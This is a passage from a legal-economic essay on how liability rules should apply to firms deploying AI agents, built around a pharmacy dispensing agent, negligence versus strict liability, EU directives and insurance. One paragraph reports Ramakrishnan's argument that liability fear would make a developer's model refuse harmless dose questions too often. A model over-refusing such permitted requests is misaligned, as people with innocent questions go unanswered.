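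The pharmacy could instead give the new version 5 percent of its orders for two weeks and have a pharmacist check all 200 of them at $1 each. Even if she catches only 75 percent of harmful errors, she has about a 78 percent chance of catching at least one and discovering the fault before the full release. A pharmacy that skipped this $200 precaution would probably be negligent under the Hand formula. Clustering is therefore a good reason to take more care, through staged releases, monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent. Ordinary negligence law can already require these steps, though a statute that listed them would give deployers clearer notice.

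The clustering of errors is a poor reason to make the pharmacy pay for every error. Staged release does little to catch isolated mistakes, since a fault that harms a patient in 1 of every 10,000 orders has only about a 1.5 percent chance of showing up in the same trial. Clustered injuries are also easier to sue over, because two hundred patients with the same injury can share the cost of a lawyer and an expert, while a patient hurt by an isolated mistake has to pay for both herself.

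### Deterring people who can respond

A clerk who poisons a patient by mistake may lose her job and will probably feel terrible, but an AI agent has nothing to lose, so any legal pressure has to fall on people who can change how it works.

That does not show that the pressure on the pharmacy should be greater. If the pharmacy pays the full cost of every injury, it already has a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Doubling the damages would push it to buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent.

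The premise has more force where the pharmacy is liable only if its managers were at fault. A clerk's conscience and fear of dismissal prevent some errors that no manager thought to look for. The AI site lacks those safeguards unless its managers build a substitute, and a patient may struggle to prove that they should have built one. This supports making the pharmacy liable without fault, to roughly the extent that an employer already is, but it doesn't justify blaming careful managers more heavily.

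### How much work to give the agent

The deployer's control over scale matters because of a familiar economic argument that Ramakrishnan discusses, drawing on the economist and legal scholar Steven Shavell. Negligence law encourages people to act carefully, but it often has little effect on how much they do something. For example, a truck driver might take a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier, exposing more pedestrians to danger. Hardly any judge would let a jury call that negligent, however small the benefit. If the driver had to pay for any accident regardless of fault, he would take the longer route only when it was worth the extra risk.

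Suppose a pharmacy has taken every reasonable precaution, and each order still carries $0.50 of expected harm. It is considering a campaign to sell refills that customers barely need, which would bring in 100,000 extra orders at a profit of $0.30 each. Under a negligence rule, the pharmacy would gain $30,000, while about five more patients would be hurt and bear $50,000 in losses. Under strict liability, the pharmacy would have to pay for those losses, so it would lose $20,000 on the campaign and would drop it.

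The argument for liability without fault applies to clerks too, but a pharmacy that wants clerks to fill another 100,000 orders has to recruit and train about ten people. It can give an agent the same extra work in an afternoon. This difference is the best reason to think that liability without fault matters more for agents.

Gabriel Weil makes a broader claim than Shavell, that negligence law cannot reach the decision to go ahead at all. Ramakrishnan rejects this claim and adds that the line between doing something too much and doing it carelessly is often arbitrary. But he accepts that courts leave some risky choices alone because social norms permit them. The refill campaign looks like one of those choices, so Shavell's narrower argument holds even if Weil's does not.

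Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes a firm pay for all the harm it does, although the firm cannot charge for all the good. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever somebody uses an answer to hurt themselves, it will make the model refuse too often, and many people with innocent questions will not get answers. He adds that fear of liability has probably driven useful vaccines off the market.

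An old reply to this comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a traction engine whose sparks burned a haystack. The court held that the owner of a dangerous machine should pay for the damage it does, and that the machine should not run if his profits cannot cover that damage. Shavell and Weil propose the gentler approach of keeping strict liability while subsidising activities that benefit outsiders. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, because a general grant would not change the developer's reason to refuse a particular question, and governments are unlikely to manage a subsidy precise enough to do so.

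His objection is persuasive for developers of general-purpose models but weaker for the pharmacy. Most of the benefit of a correctly filled order goes to the patient, who pays for it, so the pharmacy could add $0.50 to the price and keep operating. A charity that runs a free medical advice line with an AI agent could not do this, because it charges callers nothing but would have to compensate any it harmed.

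Herbosch likewise thinks that AI poses special difficulties mainly when a system is very complex or has large external benefits. He also contrasts a driver who chooses an autonomous vehicle with a hospital patient who does not know that staff are using AI on her. The pharmacy's patient usually does not know either, so she cannot protect herself by avoiding the agent. This makes it more important that the pharmacy has a reason to use it sparingly.

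### Letting the victim reach a jury

The difficulty of proving fault supports a lighter burden of proof, and Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction rule that would provide one. A person who showed that an AI model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to a jury, which could find for her without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care, and under a stronger version of the rule it would have to do so to avoid losing.

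The rule is related to *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which allows a jury to infer carelessness from an accident of a kind that carelessness usually causes. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction either as behaviour that would be seriously unlawful if a human did it, such as a crime, or as behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties. His main examples are extreme, such as a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself, but a tenfold overdose would probably meet the second definition.

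The rule would help most with small claims. If a patient's claim is worth $10,000 and an expert on AI systems charges $30,000, she can't afford to sue, however careless the pharmacy was. Independent experts may also be hard to find. Ramakrishnan points out that many specialists outside the leading developers used to work for them or depend on them for access to models.

He designed the rule for developers, and it should be applied more cautiously to deployers, because a malfunction is weaker evidence that they were careless. Suppose agents make 2 harmful errors per 10,000 orders at careful pharmacies and 20 at careless ones, and careless pharmacies fill a tenth of all orders. In 100,000 orders, the careless pharmacies injure 20 patients and the careful ones 18, so only about 53 percent of injuries come from careless pharmacies. If careless pharmacies fill a twentieth of the orders, the figure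 falls to about 34 percent. A failure is much stronger evidence of carelessness if careful deployers almost never have it, as with an overdose that a simple dose limit would have blocked.

The developer may also be the careless party. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a hospital case that raised a similar problem, a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had hurt him. California's highest court let him use *res ipsa loquitur* against all of them and left them to explain what had happened. A court could treat the pharmacy and the developer the same way, since together they hold nearly all the evidence.

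If claims were easier to prove, the public might learn less about companies' misconduct. Someone who has to prove carelessness must investigate a company's testing and internal warnings, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the bad publicity often deters companies more than the damages do. If a pharmacy could pay 20 patients $10,000 each without such an investigation, the public might never learn that it had skipped a cheap check. Ramakrishnan still supports the malfunction rule, partly because he thinks it wrong to make a person with a good claim bear extra costs for the public's benefit. Victims would also keep looking for misconduct, since evidence of it can increase their damages. The worry is more serious for full strict liability, because a pharmacy that can't win by showing it was careful has no reason to produce its records.

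### Keeping the more dangerous delegate

The main objection to stricter duties is that they could leave patients with the more dangerous delegate. In the running example, the clerks injure 40 patients a year and the agent injures 20, at an average loss of $10,000. Suppose 30 of the clerks' errors are careless in the legal sense, and a careful clerk would have avoided 15 of the agent's. Suppose also that the managers are not at fault and that the agent costs $120,000 a year more to run. Switching to the agent is worthwhile because it prevents $200,000 of harm a year, but whether the pharmacy will switch depends on which injuries it has to pay for.

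| What the pharmacy pays for | Claims if it keeps the clerks | Claims plus extra running costs if it uses the agent | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks' careless errors only | $300,000 | $120,000 | Agent |
| Errors a careful clerk would have avoided, by either | $300,000 | $270,000 | Agent |
| Clerks' careless errors, but every error by the agent | $300,000 | $320,000 | Clerks |
| Every error by either | $400,000 | $320,000 | Agent |

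Under the third rule, the pharmacy keeps its clerks and 20 more patients get hurt each year. The fourth rule charges the pharmacy as much for the agent as the third does, but more for the clerks, so the pharmacy makes the safer choice. The extra injuries under the third rule come from treating the clerks and the agent differently. The first rule happens to lead to the safer choice with these numbers, but it would favour the agent even if the agent injured 60 patients.

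The objection is much weaker when an agent is cheaper than the people it replaces. If this agent saved $100,000 a year in wages, the pharmacy would choose it under all four rules. Duties with a high fixed cost, such as a compulsory annual audit, could still stop a village pharmacy from adopting a safer agent.

Supporters of stricter duties can reply that much of what they want is only equal treatment. An employer already pays for its clerks' careless errors even when it is not at fault, so the second rule in the table would extend that liability to AI agents. It would also fit Ayres and Balkin's principle that automation should not reduce anyone's duty of care. This answers the objection well, but only for the 15 errors that a careful clerk would have avoided. Anyone who wants the pharmacy to pay for the other five must either change the rule for clerks as well or explain why agents are special.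 The most plausible explanation is that an agent's work is easy to expand, but they must weigh this against the injuries that follow when pharmacies keep their clerks.

A Rhode Island bill came close to the equal rule. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), it would have made developers liable for injuries to non-users when the AI's act would count as negligent or intentional if a human had done it, even if the developer had taken care. The commentary calls this a significant departure from negligence law, and warns that judges without technical expertise could shape AI development in unintended ways while norms are still forming. The departure looks smaller compared with what employers already owe for their employees' errors. But the bill was aimed at developers, so it would not have changed the pharmacy's own liability.

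### Older kinds of strict liability

Courts already impose liability without fault in several other situations, and lawyers have proposed most of them as models for AI.

Like an AI agent, an animal acts on its own and cannot owe legal duties. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's keeper is strictly liable for harm caused by a dangerous tendency unusual for the dog's kind if he knows, or has reason to know, of that tendency. The keeper of a wild animal, such as a tiger, is strictly liable even without such knowledge. If courts treated the agent like a dog, the pharmacy would be liable only for carelessness until it learned, say, that its agent dropped decimal points. After that, it would be liable for harm from every such error, however hard it tried to prevent them.

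The comparison is attractive because it ties the heavier burden to something the deployer knew. But a pharmacy that keeps running an agent after such a warning is often negligent anyway, so the rule would matter mainly when the pharmacy's sensible precautions failed. It would not cover errors that all such agents make, because those are normal for that kind of agent. It would give managers another reason to avoid finding out about faults, although they would gain less from this because the rule also covers faults they have reason to know about.

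Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, is harder to apply. Under the third *Restatement of Torts*, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Ramakrishnan argues that AI development will fit this definition less and less as more companies build powerful models. He also notes that courts usually hold the users of dangerous things liable, not the sellers. This counts against deployers, since they are users. Even so, using an agent that fills prescriptions with fewer errors than clerks make bears little resemblance to blasting. The category might suit a laboratory that lets an agent run experiments on dangerous viruses without supervision.

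Product liability mostly does not apply to deployers. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, although a federal court in Florida held in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that a chatbot was one. Ramakrishnan stresses that the doctrine covers only harm from sold or distributed products. The pharmacy sells tablets but does not sell or distribute its agent, so this liability would fall on the developer.

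Some versions of the doctrine also depend on what the product's buyer would expect, which can disadvantage people harmed by a product they didn't buy. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, victims sued the makers of the fertiliser in the bomb. A court dismissed the claim because the victims could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The pharmacy is the buyer of the dispensing agent, so if the developer had disclosed an error rate of 2 in 10,000, a court that made the same mistake might decide that the agent had performed as its buyer expected, whatever the patient expected.

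Herbosch would help such patients by treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a manufacturer is liable however careful it was. A developer whose training data included hardly any handwritten prescriptions could then be liable for the agent's mistakes with them, even if it was not at fault. This stretches the term, since a manufacturing defect normally affects one unit, while poor training data affects every copy of the agent.

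Professional malpractice can be a more lenient standard than ordinary negligence. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, explains that the jury considers only whether the professional departed from customary practice, and may not decide for itself what would have been reasonable. He reserves this treatment for work that requires subjective judgment, carries a high risk of bad outcomes and provides a vital service. In his view, building AI systems does not yet meet the last condition, so he would apply strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he expects courts to move to malpractice rules where experts disagree and to reasonable care where they agree.

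His case for strict liability depends partly on society being able to manage without AI, so that little is lost if liability drives some suppliers away. That claim is hard to defend for an agent that halves a pharmacy's injuries. A malpractice rule for deployers carries a different danger, because it would let professional custom set the standard of care. If most pharmacists approved an agent's orders without looking, the custom would protect each of them, whereas a jury applying ordinary negligence could find the whole profession careless.

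Abraham and Sharkey conclude in *Untangling AI Liability* that no single rule will suit every use of AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation according to the setting, even though the common law has moved towards more uniform standards for centuries. This seems sensible, since the models above suit a pharmacy and a virus laboratory so differently. The approach will be difficult to apply where these settings overlap. One agent might dispense tablets, reorder stock and answer patients' questions, and lawyers will argue over which of those jobs caused an injury.

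### How far European law reaches a deployer

The European Union has chosen liability without fault, but mainly for developers. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers AI software even if customers reach it only through the cloud. The preamble describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved the directive's starting date by a day, so the new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Agents that pharmacies installed by that date generally stay under the 1985 directive, which left it uncertain whether software was a product.

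The tablets are products too, but they were not defective, only the wrong strength, and the European Union's new rules do not cover services as such. National law therefore governs the liability of a pharmacy that uses an agent it did not develop, and the developer is the only party the patient can sue without proving fault.

Her claim against the developer is also limited, because she must show that the agent was defective, which roughly means less safe than people are entitled to expect. The rules on disclosure and presumptions help her, but the developer can argue that nobody is entitled to expect an agent that never errs, especially one with half the error rate of clerks. If the pharmacy gave a sound agent an out-of-date dosing table, the fault is probably the pharmacy's. She has a stronger claim if the developer supplied a bad update, because under the Directive a developer that can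 still supply updates keeps control of the product. The Directive imposes no liability for an agent that only costs people money, invades their privacy or discriminates against them.

A second measure would have helped the patient in a claim against the pharmacy. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) describes the proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission approved in September 2022, as an attempt to strengthen the procedural protection of claimants. The draft covered providers of high-risk AI systems and deployers, which it called "users." A court could have ordered a provider or deployer to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presumed that its fault had caused the harm. The patient would still have had to establish the fault, so the proposal made proof easier without introducing strict liability.

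In February 2025 the Commission said it expected to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice of withdrawal appeared that October. European law has therefore become stricter for developers, while most deployers remain subject to their own countries' rules.

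### Who bears the loss in the end

A pharmacy that pays a patient can try to recover the money from the developer, but its contract with the developer may prevent it. Suppose the pharmacy pays $60,000 a year for its agent, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If a fault in the model injures 200 patients and the pharmacy pays them $2 million, it can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. A hospital chain might negotiate better terms, but a village pharmacy will probably have to accept the standard ones. A strict duty on deployers alone could leave most of the loss with a firm that cannot repair the model, and give the developer little financial reason to repair it. However, the contract does not bind the patients, so the limit matters less where they can sue the developer directly.

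Placing all the liability on the developer would give deployers less reason to check their agents' work. The developer would raise its price to cover the expected claims, perhaps by $0.50 an order. Unless it could tell which pharmacies checked their agents' work, it would charge them all the same surcharge. There is a good case for letting an injured patient sue both the developer and the pharmacy, then dividing the loss between them according to what each could have prevented.

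Insurance affects how much liability a deployer can bear, and Abraham and Sharkey argue that its availability should influence what liability is reasonable. Ramakrishnan worries that developers of general-purpose models will be difficult to insure because people can misuse the models in so many ways. The pharmacy is easier to insure because its agent does one job and the pharmacy knows how many orders it fills.

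Shared faults are the main problem for a deployer's insurer. If 100 pharmacies ran Agent B, which has a one in ten chance each year of a fault that injures 200 patients, the insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year on average, but $200 million in a year when one fault struck them all. It would have to hold far more money in reserve than for independent faults, or limit what it pays for a single fault. If it set a limit, patients could recover losses above it only from each pharmacy's own assets, even under a strict duty.

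Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can weaken the incentive to take care when a disaster would bankrupt the firm. He writes about catastrophes that could cost trillions of dollars, but his reasoning also applies to a pharmacy with $500,000 in assets and no insurance. Suppose it has the same one in ten chance of a fault that injures 200 patients, and an automatic stop costing $20,000 a year would limit the injuries to 50. The stop would prevent $150,000 of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, though, the pharmacy gains nothing by buying it, because it would go bankrupt whether the claims came to $500,000 or $2 million. Under a negligence rule, the stop might persuade a jury that the pharmacy had been careful, which would save the business. A one in ten chance of saving $500,000 is worth $50,000, which is more than the stop costs.

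Compulsory insurance could correct this incentive, provided the policy covered all 200 injuries. The insurer would then save $150,000 a year in expected claims if the pharmacy installed the stop, and could require the stop as a condition of cover.
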